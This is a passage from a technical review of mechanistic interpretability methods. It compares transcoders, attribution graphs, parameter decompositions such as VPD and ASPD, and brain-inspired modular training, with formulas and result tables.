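| 1% | 0.20 / 0.19 | 0.94 / 0.95 |
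| 8% | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.94 / 0.69 |

In the top row the two properties are unrelated, and splitting makes the description slightly longer. In the bottom row they usually occur together, so a separate feature for the combination is worth having. A plain sparsity penalty favours splitting in both cases.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained autoencoders on images of handwritten digits and compared only those with the same reconstruction error. The densest codes had features for small fragments and dots, while the sparsest had features that looked like whole digits from the dataset. The code with the shortest description was between these in sparsity and had features for pen strokes that several digits share. The strokes are arguably the most useful parts for a person too, but handwritten digits are much simpler than text.

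In language models, feature splitting can remove the feature a researcher is looking for. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. Each feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, and the features became narrower as the dictionary grew.

### From features to circuits

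A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer's activity contains, but not how the next layer uses it. An MLP layer lies in between, and a feature may affect thousands of its units, each with its own activation function. To address this, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder, a wider layer with few active features that learns to predict the MLP's output from its input. Like a sparse autoencoder's loss, a transcoder's loss combines an error with a sparsity penalty, but the error is the difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP's.

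When transcoders replace the MLP layers, a feature in one layer affects a feature in a later layer mostly through multiplication and addition, so a researcher can calculate how much each feature contributes to another.

Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Similar features often appear in several layers in a row, and a cross-layer transcoder can merge them into one. Merging shortened the average path between prompt and answer from 3.7 steps to 2.3 on an analogy about capital cities.

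Their largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. When it replaced all the MLP layers at once, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because the prompts excluded tokens that the original model got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence. Agreement can be much higher on a narrow task. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a substitute for a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched 98.7% of tokens on the study's own prompts.

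To explain a single prediction, Ameisen and colleagues make the substitute match the original model exactly. They fix the attention patterns and scaling factors at their values in the original model and add error terms for whatever the transcoder missed. Shi and colleagues point out that these error terms absorb every failure of the transcoder, so the exact match is not evidence of a good explanation.

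An attribution graph shows how this adjusted model produced one output. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The edge from feature s to feature t has strength

A = a_s × w,

where a_s is the activation of s and w is the total weight of the paths from s to t. For example, a feature with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5. A feature's incoming edges add up to its total input before the activation function.

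Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. They then score the remaining graph's completeness, which is the share of the input to important nodes that it accounts for. For one prompt about an acronym, they found the following trade-off.

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
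| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

They use the third setting by default, so a researcher who wants a diagram small enough to take in at once gives up a substantial part of the explanation.

Because the graph holds attention patterns fixed, it also doesn't explain why the model attends where it does. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the prompt. It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step depends on where the model attends. nuppal has also trained transcoders for GPT-2's attention layers, with separate features for the information sought at one position and the information available at others.

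### Grouping features into larger parts

The features in a pruned graph are still too narrow to be convenient modules, so Ameisen and colleagues group them by hand into supernodes. Given one prompt, an 18-layer model abbreviated "National Digital Analytics Group" with the letters DAG. Three features responded to "Digital" in different contexts and forms, but only the word's initial D mattered for the acronym, so the researchers grouped the three into one supernode. That supernode fed another that promoted the letter D, which fed a third for the whole acronym.

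A supernode's boundaries therefore depend on the prompt. In a question about cameras, the same three features might belong with features for electronics instead. A supernode is closer to a functional module than a single feature is, but it is a module for only one calculation, not yet a part of the whole network.

The clearest examples come from arithmetic. For 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one pathway to estimate the size of the sum and another to find its last digit from the 6 and the 9. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activations of the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, but the last digit changed to 8, as it would for 9 + 9. Reversing the features for the 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 would give a last digit of 2. The experiment supports the existence of two partly separate pathways but doesn't fully explain either. The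 model's method differs from both looking up the answer in a full table of sums and carrying digits as taught in school.

Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no clustering method could produce all the groups they needed. *ADAG* (2026) groups features only if they have similar sources of input and similar effects on the output. This keeps apart features that respond to the same thing but push the answer in opposite directions.

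*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to group the features. The model starts with the 50 most influential features, then assigns the rest in batches, and finally revises the groups. It must name each group in fewer than five words and may leave weak or unrelated features ungrouped. The grouping makes the diagram easier to read, but a sensible name doesn't show that the network uses the group as a unit.

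There is no standard method for grouping features, so *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares its groups with random ones. It covers only one model and one kind of question, in which the model must combine two facts.

### From one prompt to the whole network

Each attribution graph covers one prompt, and there are too many possible prompts to graph them all. A description of the whole network therefore needs connections that hold for every prompt, which transcoders seem to provide. When one feature writes directly to the residual stream and another reads from it, the connection between them has a fixed strength, called a virtual weight. A table of all the virtual weights would be a kind of connectome for the substitute model.

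Because of superposition in the residual stream, two features can have a large virtual weight just because their directions overlap. Ameisen and colleagues found such connections, which they call interference weights, even between features that are never active together. Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together made the list of connections easier to read, but it changed the ranking of connections that were not interference. It also understates inhibition, since a feature that successfully suppresses another will rarely be active at the same time.

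In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied a one-layer model with about 2.9 million parameters, which was small enough for them to measure the problem directly. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features and wrote out all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs, including those that determine attention.

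The weight from "IN" to "utions" is an example of interference. It is the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output, yet "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. The model can still complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". Other parts of the model counteract the weight, so it rarely affects the prediction. The connection bypasses the transcoder, so a badly trained transcoder can't be the cause.

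Turner and colleagues score each weight in two ways. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, and its helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove it. A weight with negative helpfulness makes predictions worse. For a weight w that leads directly to one output, effectiveness is the average of

½ p(1 − p)(sw)²,

where s is the activation of the source and p is the probability of the output. Take s = 1. A weight of 2 towards an output with a probability of one in a million scores 0.000002. A weight of only 0.5 towards an output with a probability of 0.3 scores about 0.026, or 13,000 times as much. This is why sorting by effectiveness moved "utions" far down the list and "E" up to second place.

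Nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful, but those with moderate scores were a mix of helpful and harmful. Ranking weights by effectiveness can therefore identify the main connections, but it leaves some interference.

Turner and colleagues could prune most of the model's 331 million weights with little effect on its loss of 3.38 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But the remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, or 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. When they kept only 1%, roughly the original number, performance dropped sharply.

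A better score might not help much. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% lowered the loss on average. Many of these contribute little, and Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of the weights provide 90% of the total benefit. But that is still about 8 million weights, and the estimate ignores how the effects of removing many weights might combine. Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong parts for a sparse description. For instance, a rule that applies to all French words takes many weights if every word is a separate part, but might take only one if French words are treated as a single part.

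Another approach is to train the transcoders to have few connections. In *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, two features are either connected or not, so nobody has to choose a threshold afterwards. The version described there needs so much memory that it is hard to apply to large models.

### When the substitute takes a shortcut

A transcoder has a different form from the layer it replaces. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the transcoder's readable features might not correspond to anything in the original model, even if the outputs match.

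In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained a transcoder to imitate a layer that computes the absolute value of each input using two units, one for positive values and one for negative values. One input, with its first three values equal to 1, made up 5% of the training examples. The transcoder learned an extra feature that recognised this input and produced the whole answer at once, even though the original layer had memorised nothing. The sparsity penalty was lower for one active feature than for three, so training favoured this shortcut.

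Olah replies that a transcoder has limited room to diverge from the original because it has to match the original's output after every layer. Two sorting algorithms that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably be the same algorithm. Olah also added a penalty for differences between the Jacobians of the layer and the transcoder, which removed the memorised feature in the toy example. Olah presents this result as very preliminary, and doubts that a perfect match would be desirable in real models, because superposition adds small responses that a clean explanation should leave out.

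The argument about matching every step is weaker for cross-layer transcoders. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests one on a two-layer network with four true-or-false inputs, a, b, c and d. The first layer checks whether exactly one of a and b is true, and does the same for c and d. The second layer checks whether both conditions hold. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly on all 16 inputs, but with enough pressure for sparsity, none of its second-layer features was ever active. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly, even though cutting the link between the layers in the original network breaks the calculation.

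The loss encourages this shortcut because it rises only slightly when an already active feature writes to later layers, and rises more when another feature activates later. Similar signs appear in real models. A cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders for each layer had similar numbers across layers. This evidence is indirect, since nobody knows GPT-2's true circuits.

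Researchers can check an attribution graph by changing features in the original model, as Ameisen and colleagues did with addition. In their graphs, the influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. The overall pattern of changes after an intervention was fairly similar in the substitute and original models one layer later, but the errors grew quickly over subsequent layers. Attribution graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses about a model, but the important hypotheses need separate testing.

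It is less clear how much a skipped step matters if the predictions are still correct. One commenter on the cross-layer study argued that it matters only when it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on values other than true and false. The researchers replied that different methods can give the same output for every input. The commenter's standard may be enough for predicting a model's behaviour, but finding the network's own modules requires a substitute that follows the same steps as the network. Dividing up the original weights would avoid using a substitute layer, and researchers have compared the resulting components with transcoders.

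## The view that the parts are components of the weights

A transcoder has its own weights, so it can reproduce a layer's outputs without computing them the way the layer does. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, instead look for modules in the network's original weights. Those weights store everything the network learns in training, so they argue that its mechanisms should be components of the weights.

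A network's weights, written out in a fixed order, form a list of numbers. Parameter components are lists of the same length that add up, number by number, to the original. A weight of 0.9 might be 0.5 in one component, 0.4 in another and zero in the rest. Csordás and colleagues' masks were cruder because they could only keep or delete a whole weight.

Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that has learned that the sky is blue. One component could contain everything in the weights that stores this fact, even if the units involved lie in several layers. Removing the component should change the network's predictions on a text about the sky but not on a recipe.

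Such components can span several units, attention heads or layers. There can also be more components than units, so superposition is no obstacle in principle. The sum of any subset of them is a set of weights that the original network could have had, whereas a transcoder can compute things that the layer it approximates can't.

There are endless ways to split a network's weights into components, and most of them don't help explain how it works. Braun and colleagues derive three requirements from the minimum description length principle. The components must sum to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. Goodfire, where several of these researchers now work, describes the goal as finding the "atoms" of neural network computation.

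### From attributions to random ablations

Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, starts with a fixed number of components and adjusts them through training. For each input, it estimates from gradients how much each component contributes to the output. It then runs the network with only the k largest contributors and penalises any difference from the original output. It also penalises complicated components and any difference between the sum of the components and the original weights.

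The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, but it was hard to use on anything larger. Every component took up as much memory as the whole network, the researcher had to guess k, and gradients can be a poor indicator of what a network's output depends on.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed all three problems. They built components from small pieces that each belong to a single weight matrix, the table of weights between one set of activations and the next. They also replaced the gradient estimates with a direct test. A piece is unimportant on an input if they can remove it, wholly or partly, without changing the output. During training, they removed random amounts of the supposedly unimportant pieces and penalised any change in the output.

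The two methods gave different results on a toy network with 50 units that had to compute 100 functions, one for each input. Both split the units' input weights into 100 components, one per function. The attribution-based method did the same with the output weights. The stochastic method found 50 pieces there, but many were active even when only one input was, so they seem to form a single large component.

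Bushnaq and colleagues think a poor choice of k produced the earlier answer. But they did not know in advance which answer was right, even for a network this small. Their own method also produced about 100 pieces when they set the penalty on importance too high. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they and others later traced much of this splitting to a fault in the training procedure.

### Adversarial decomposition, step by step

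That paper introduces adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) and applies it to a small language model. The method divides each weight matrix W into subcomponents and a remainder:

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ.

Each subcomponent u_c v_cᵀ is a rank-one matrix that reads from one direction, v_c, and writes to one direction, u_c. If the dot product of v_c and the input is 3, the subcomponent adds 3u_c to the output. A matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns has about 2.4 million weights, but each of its subcomponents can be stored as only 3,840 numbers. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows computations in superposition.

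The remainder Δ is the difference between W and the sum of the subcomponents. Including it makes the sum exact by definition, so without further conditions the remainder could contain all of W. VPD therefore counts the remainder as unimportant on every input, which means the network has to work without it.

For every token, a second network gives each subcomponent a causal importance g between 0 and 1. An importance of 1 means the model needs the subcomponent at that token, and 0 means that removing all or part of it should make no difference. Going by its published dimensions, this second network has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model it analyses, and VPD's objective includes no penalty for them.

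The next step tests the importances by ablation. Each subcomponent is multiplied by a mask,

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always keeps its full strength. With an importance of 0 its strength can be anything from 0 to 1, and with an importance of 0.6 it can be anything from 0.6 to 1. The masked subcomponents, plus a masked remainder, add up to new weights W′. These should give nearly the same predictions as W for every choice of r.

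There are far too many choices of r to try them all. Some masks in training use random values of r, as in the stochastic method. Others come from an adversary, an optimiser that adjusts r to make the predictions as bad as possible. Random masks alone are too weak a test. When the VPD team trained without the adversary, some values of r made the predictions worse than random.

The objective is a weighted sum of five terms. In the table, f(x; W) is the model's prediction for text x with weights W, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. S is a subcomponent's total gᵖ over a batch of tokens. The sums run over all subcomponents, and the method averages them over tokens.

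| Term | Formula | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial error | D(f(x; W), f(x; W′)), with r from the adversary | Predictions that survive the most damaging removals |
| Random error | D(f(x; W), f(x; W′)), with random r | Predictions that survive typical removals |
| Importance | Σ gᵖ | Few subcomponents in use on each token |
| Frequency | Σ gᵖ log₂(1 + S) | Subcomponents that the model needs on few tokens |
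| Remainder | Mean squared entry of Δ | Subcomponents that nearly sum to W |

The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings gᵖ closer to a count of the subcomponents in use. The importance term's coefficient acts as the exchange rate λ and needs careful tuning, because too high a value makes the predictions poor and too low a value leaves too many subcomponents active.

The frequency term penalizes combining unrelated jobs in one subcomponent, which the importance term does not. Suppose there are two unrelated jobs, each done on a different 100 tokens. Before averaging, the importance term is 200 whether the jobs share a subcomponent or have one each. The frequency term is 200 × log₂ 201, or about 1,530, if they share one, and 2 × 100 × log₂ 101, or about 1,332, if they don't. The VPD team added this term after seeing subcomponents whose job seemed to depend on whether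 the input was strongly positive or strongly negative along the direction they read, much like the two poles of Cammarata's units.

### Why unneeded parts must be removable in any combination

A decomposition can be useless even if the predictions stay the same when all its unimportant subcomponents are removed at once. The VPD paper gives an example.

A set of components can sum to the original weights and reproduce every output on the training data, yet be only a lookup table. Such a set would have one component for each training text, chosen to make the network produce the right output for that text, with an importance of 1 on that text and 0 on all others. One more component, unimportant on every text, would make the sum equal the original weights. Someone could construct this set without looking inside the network.

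For example, a network with a single weight of 2 doubles its input. If there are 100 training inputs, the lookup table has 100 components of 2, one for each input, and a final component of −198, which add up to 2. With only the seventh component switched on, the network doubles the seventh input correctly. The eighth component is supposed to be unimportant on that input, so it should be safe to leave on as well, but the network then multiplies the input by four. A test that tries removing every combination of unimportant components therefore rejects the lookup table.

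The stricter test also keeps VPD from overlooking components that cancel each other out. If two components push the output in opposite directions, removing both may change nothing while removing either one alone changes the output a lot, so VPD has to count both as important.

Researchers could also merge explanations of single predictions into an account of the whole network. If one set of components explains the model's behaviour on one text and another set explains it on a second text, the two sets together should still work on both. There is no such assurance for attribution graphs built with transcoders.

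An unrestricted adversary would be too strict a test, however. In superposition, every inactive circuit adds a little noise, which normally mostly cancels out. An adversary could remove only the inactive circuits whose noise is negative, which would change the output even if the decomposition were good. The VPD team therefore make the adversary use the same values of r for every text in a batch when they evaluate a decomposition, so that it has to find systematic faults. They have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough.

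The requirement should also prevent feature splitting, since narrow duplicates would interfere with each other when left on together. To test this, the VPD team ran the method with between half and four times the usual number of available subcomponents. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. When the team compared small and large per-layer transcoders, 57% of the features in the small one had more than one close match in the large one. The figure was 2.7% for the smallest and largest VPD runs.

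### Results on a small language model

The VPD team's language model has four layers and 67 million parameters, of which about 28 million are in the 24 matrices they decomposed. They started the decomposition with 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 remained in use after training. Processing an average token requires about 205 of them.

The original model's loss is 2.71. The table shows how much worse the predictions become when the model uses only the subcomponents, without the remainder. The last column gives the share of the original model's training needed to reach each loss.

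| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| All, with random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The subcomponents together perform nearly as well as the original weights. Keeping only the important ones raises the loss slightly, but the decline in performance is more serious than it looks. A language model's loss falls mostly early in training, so even a small rise can undo the gains from much of the later training.

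Adversarial masks do much more damage. The divergence from the original predictions is 0.83 after 20 steps of the adversary's search, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so a long enough search can make the predictions far worse than uniform guessing. The VPD team don't want complete robustness, but they think a decomposition could be much more robust than this one. Until one is found, it is uncertain whether explanations of separate predictions can be merged.

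The decomposition is also not clearly shorter than the weights. Writing down the 9,972 subcomponents takes between 15 and 38 million numbers, depending on which matrices they come from, while the matrices contain 28 million weights. The description is shorter for a single token, because the 205 subcomponents a reader needs take at most 0.8 million numbers, or less than 3% of the weights. The VPD team themselves doubt that the length of the weights is the right length to minimise.

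VPD lost less accuracy for a given number of active parts than transcoders trained in the usual way, which is to imitate each layer separately. This held however the team counted the parts. But VPD trains on the model's final predictions, and its advantage disappeared when the team trained transcoders on those predictions too.

The retrained transcoders had a different weakness. A transcoder can receive either the original model's activations or activations that already contain errors from the transcoders in earlier layers. The table shows how much the loss rose when substitutes replaced all the MLP layers. The transcoder figures are for a separate transcoder in each layer.

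| Substitute | Original activations | Activations with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations with errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The transcoders did best under the conditions they were trained under and failed badly when conditions changed. Those trained on activations with errors had apparently learned to correct the errors as well as imitate the layers. VPD never had the lowest loss, but its loss varied little between tests, which is good evidence that its subcomponents stay closer to the original computation.

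VPD scored about as well as ordinary transcoders on a test of interpretability, once importances below 0.1 were ignored. In the test, a language model read several passages in which a subcomponent was important and one in which it wasn't, and had to pick the odd one out.

Repeated runs of VPD agree less well than repeated runs of ordinary per-layer transcoders. The VPD team ran the method from several random starting values and compared each subcomponent with its closest match in another run. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average was 0.48 for the directions that subcomponents write and 0.52 for those they read, compared with 0.81 for the transcoders. The team suggests that a network may have many equally good decompositions, in which case the boundaries in any one run depend partly on chance.

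VPD's clearest gain is in attention layers, which transcoders for MLP layers leave unexplained. In the second layer, a pair of subcomponents that are active on nearly every token appears to direct attention to the previous token. One is in the query matrix, which helps determine where a position attends, and the other is in the key matrix, which helps determine which positions attend to it. The pair has this effect in several attention heads at once, so studying one head at a time would reveal only part of the mechanism.

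### One pronoun and one edit

The model assigns "her" a probability of 0.586 as the next word after "The princess lost". To find out how, the VPD team searched twice for the smallest set of subcomponents that would preserve this prediction, once with adversarial masks and once without.

Without the adversary, six subcomponents were enough, and they form two pathways. One carries the subject's gender (female) from "princess" to "lost" through the attention layer near the end of the model. The other detects the verb and makes a pronoun more likely. Together they give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model.

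The six subcomponents are an incomplete circuit, though they look complete. When an adversary could choose which of the other subcomponents to leave on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The search with adversarial masks kept 150 subcomponents, including ones that fit closely with the same two pathways, and with these the probability fell only to 0.443. The six can produce the right answer, but they can't suppress other parts of the model that make different words more likely. Researchers tested many published circuits with the easier method of switching off everything outside the circuit together, so those circuits may be missing parts for the same reason.

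Removing the last subcomponent in the pathway from "princess" changed the full model's top prediction to "his", which is direct evidence for that pathway. The team also found six subcomponents that predict "his" after "The prince lost". With only those six, the model also predicted "his" for the princess, which suggests that the male pronoun is the default.

If a subcomponent has a clear function, it should also be possible to change that function by hand. The VPD team chose a subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and largely inactive on colons elsewhere. They kept its read direction and replaced its write direction with one that promotes the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

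For comparison, the VPD team trained a LoRA, a small set of additional weights, to make the same change. With 947 examples, the LoRA disturbed the model's other predictions less than the manual edit did, near emoticons and in other text. With only ten examples, it disturbed them less near emoticons but more elsewhere. The team describe their example as cherry-picked, since the model has several subcomponents devoted to emoticons. The edit shows that interpreting one subcomponent correctly can be enough to change a behaviour, but ordinary training still works better when examples are available.

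### Grouping subcomponents into modules

A subcomponent belongs to one matrix, while a functional module may need several. The pathway from "princess" alone runs through matrices in two layers. An appendix to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes a way to combine subcomponents into larger components by minimising

Σ s_i (log₂ k + α r_i).

Here k is the number of groups, s_i is the number of tokens on which group i is active, and r_i is the number of subcomponents in it. A group is active on a token when any of its subcomponents is. Each time a group is active, identifying it takes log₂ k bits, and the reader then has r_i subcomponents to inspect. The parameter α sets how heavily inspecting each subcomponent counts.

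At α = 0, the cheapest answer is to put everything in one group, because it takes no bits to name the only group there is. At very high values, subcomponents stay separate unless they are almost always active together. For two subcomponents that are active equally often, merging lowers the total if

α < (c / (1 − c)) × (log₂ k) / 2,

where c is the share of one's active tokens on which the other is active too. With 9,972 groups, α = 1 merges the pair if they coincide more than 13% of the time. The threshold is about 60% at α = 10 and 90% at α = 60. Unlike Peixoto's method, this one leaves the number of groups largely to the researcher.

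The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group. It repeatedly merges two groups, choosing at random but strongly favouring the merges that give the shortest description, until only one group remains. The researchers then go back to the point where further merging stopped shortening the description.

The VPD paper did not tune α carefully and rarely used the groups, because it found most subcomponents readable without them. One group it mentions contains three subcomponents, spread over two attention layers, that respond to opening angle brackets. The grouping method considers only whether subcomponents are active at the same token. A query subcomponent at one word and a key subcomponent at an earlier word can take part in the same calculation without ever being active together, so the method has no basis for grouping them. VPD is a tested way to find small pieces of a network,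 but only a preliminary way to assemble them into modules.

### Tying weights to features

VPD learns mainly from the model's final predictions, which can be many layers away from the matrix it is dividing. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue in *Weights Read and Write Features* that this makes VPD hard to apply to larger models. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), combines a sparse autoencoder with a decomposition of the weights.

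ASPD learns features of the residual stream and pairs each one with a rank-one weight component. When the feature is active, the component is switched on, and otherwise it is off. For a matrix W with input x, the components have to reproduce the output Wx directly:

Wx ≈ Σ g_c (v_c · x) u_c,

where g_c is 1 if feature c is active and 0 if not. A second error term makes the same features reconstruct the residual stream. About 32 features are active per token. Each component therefore comes with a feature that indicates when the network uses it.

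Cao and colleagues compared the method with VPD on one matrix from each of three models, the largest of which, Qwen-3-8B, has about 8 billion parameters. They also included a transcoder, which they treat as a special case of parameter decomposition. In the odd-one-out test, random guessing scores 0.2. In the editing test, they removed the components that most affected a chosen feature and measured how much of the resulting change fell on that feature, relative to removing random components, so a score of 1 is no better than random.

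| Test | Model | ASPD | Transcoder | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd one out | GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Odd one out | Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Odd one out | Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Editing | GPT-2 small | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Editing | Gemma-2-2B | 2.7 | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| Editing | Qwen-3-8B | 6.7 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

Ignoring importances below 0.1 raised VPD's odd-one-out score to 0.53 on GPT-2 small, but the score stayed close to chance on the two larger models. Those near-chance scores are a serious problem for VPD as it stands. VPD might still work on larger models with more tuning, which the VPD team say a new model usually needs.

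The editing scores also need some caution. In ASPD's best result on a single feature, which was 6.7 times better than random, only about 5% of the total change fell on the intended feature. Cao and colleagues also defined the features with a separate sparse autoencoder, trained in much the same way as their own method. This choice may favour methods that learn from activations.

Proponents of this view have decomposed only one whole model, GPT-2 small, dividing 72 matrices into 442,368 components. If all the components are in use, describing them takes twelve times as many numbers as describing the matrices. The components still helped refine the account of a known circuit that completes a sentence by choosing between two names. Removing one pair of query and key components from the weights largely suppressed the attention pattern that helps the model avoid the repeated name.

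ASPD drops two of VPD's central requirements. Its components don't have to sum to the original weights, and inactive ones don't have to be removable in every combination. Its objective therefore doesn't rule out narrow components like those in the lookup table. Cao and colleagues accept that the removal requirement should prevent feature splitting, but they had trouble combining it with readable components. When they added a version of the requirement to the transcoder, the odd-one-out score on Qwen-3-8B fell from 0.60 to 0.22.

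## The view that modules must be trained in

Weight decomposition, like the other approaches so far, starts from an already trained network and can find modules only if the network has them. Some researchers doubt that ordinary training produces separable parts. If they are right, a short and faithful modular account of a trained network may not exist. They would apply the complexity penalty during training, so that it can change the network itself.

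*Seeing Is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) explains why ordinary training gives modular networks no advantage. Shuffling the units in a layer, and moving each unit's weights with it, changes neither the function the network computes nor the usual penalties on weights, so nothing keeps related units together. In a brain, long connections use energy and space and delay signals, so evolution can favour brains that do related work in one place. A modular artificial network, however, doesn't necessarily make fewer errors than a non-modular one.

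A complexity penalty applied after training only lets researchers choose a point on one network's accuracy-complexity frontier. Changing how the network is trained can produce a better frontier, on which a short explanation is more accurate.

The results for networks that are already trained leave plenty of room for improvement. VPD's subcomponents, for example, take about as many numbers to describe as the weights they replace. This may be a limitation of the method, though, and ordinary training clearly produces some structure. Han and colleagues found double dissociations between broad domains in standard language models, and Arora and colleagues traced sparse circuits through the units of such models. The case for changing the training is therefore stronger when the goal is a complete, fine-grained account of a network than when it is a coarse division.

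### When a finished network counts as decomposable

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, define what it would take for a trained classifier to be decomposable. They divide it into one component per class. Each component scores how well an input fits its class, and the highest score decides the answer. The division has to meet three conditions:

- On inputs near the boundary between two classes, the components together disagree with the original network at most a share ε of the time.
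- Of the units that any two components use between them, at most a share γ (their overlap) belongs to both.
- Every component is smaller than the original network by at least a share η.

The first condition focuses on inputs for which the network's top two scores are close, because damage to a network usually changes those answers first. The other two conditions exclude divisions in which every component is a copy of the whole network. Lee and colleagues set ε to 0.1, γ to 0.5 and η to 0.3, and treated the 20% of inputs with the smallest gap between the top two scores as the boundary.

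They built the components by copying the network once for each class and training a mask that switched off half the units in each copy, leaving the weights unchanged. They tested the method on BERT-small, a small language model, using two classification tasks, and on two image classifiers using CIFAR-10.

| Network | Task | Disagreement near boundaries | Largest overlap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
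| BERT-small | Encyclopedia entries, 14 topics | 0.05 | 0.36 | Pass |
| BERT-small | News articles, 4 topics | 0.21 | 0.40 | Fail |
| ResNet-34 | Photographs, 10 classes | Above 0.1 | Below 0.5 | Fail |
| DeiT-small | Photographs, 10 classes | Above 0.1 | Below 0.5 | Fail |

In the image networks, components that shared few units gave too many wrong answers, and accurate components shared nearly all their units. Lee and colleagues conclude that language networks can be divided more easily than image networks. But only one passing result supports that conclusion, and the same language network failed on the news articles.

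Even in the successful division, the components were only about as separate as two random halves of a network would be. Their largest overlap was 0.36. Two random halves would have an overlap of 0.33, since they would share about a quarter of the network's units and use three quarters between them.

The failures don't prove that a network has no modules. Lee and colleagues tried a few ways of pruning and always defined the modules by class. An image network might divide more naturally into parts that detect edges or textures, which it uses to recognize many classes.

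### Charging for long connections

Liu, Gan and Tegmark's answer to the missing incentive is brain-inspired modular training. It gives every unit a position in space and minimises

loss = prediction error + λ Σ d|w|,

where w is a weight and d is the distance between the two units it connects. A weight of 0.5 adds 0.1 to the sum if the units are 0.2 apart, but 1 if they are 2 apart. (Biases, the constants that units add to their inputs, carry a similar charge.) Training can get stuck with related units far apart, so from time to time the method also swaps the positions of two units in a layer if that shortens the wiring. The swap doesn't change what the network computes.

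The method worked as intended on simple formulas. When one output depended only on inputs 1 and 3 and the other only on inputs 2 and 4, the network split into two unconnected parts. A network that learned to add numbers modulo 59 formed three visible modules. Removing any one reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. All three contributed to the same answers, so they did not have separate jobs despite the clear boundaries in the wiring.

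In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues applied the method to a recurrent network with 400 units on a square grid. The network learned 20 tasks modelled on animal experiments. An ordinary sparsity penalty produced groups of units with similar functions, but the units in each group were scattered across the grid. When the penalty also increased with the distance between connected units, units with similar functions ended up close together and densely connected. This gave the network something like an anatomy, which a researcher could use as a first guess at its modules.

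A penalty on wiring doesn't have to reduce accuracy. Zhang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks*, trained recurrent networks of 131 units to recognise human activities from sensor data. As they raised the penalty, accuracy first improved, then levelled off and finally fell. Structural modularity was highest near the peak in accuracy. But removing any one of three modules in an example network sharply reduced its ability to recognise several activities, so these modules were only partly specialised.

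### Language models with very few weights

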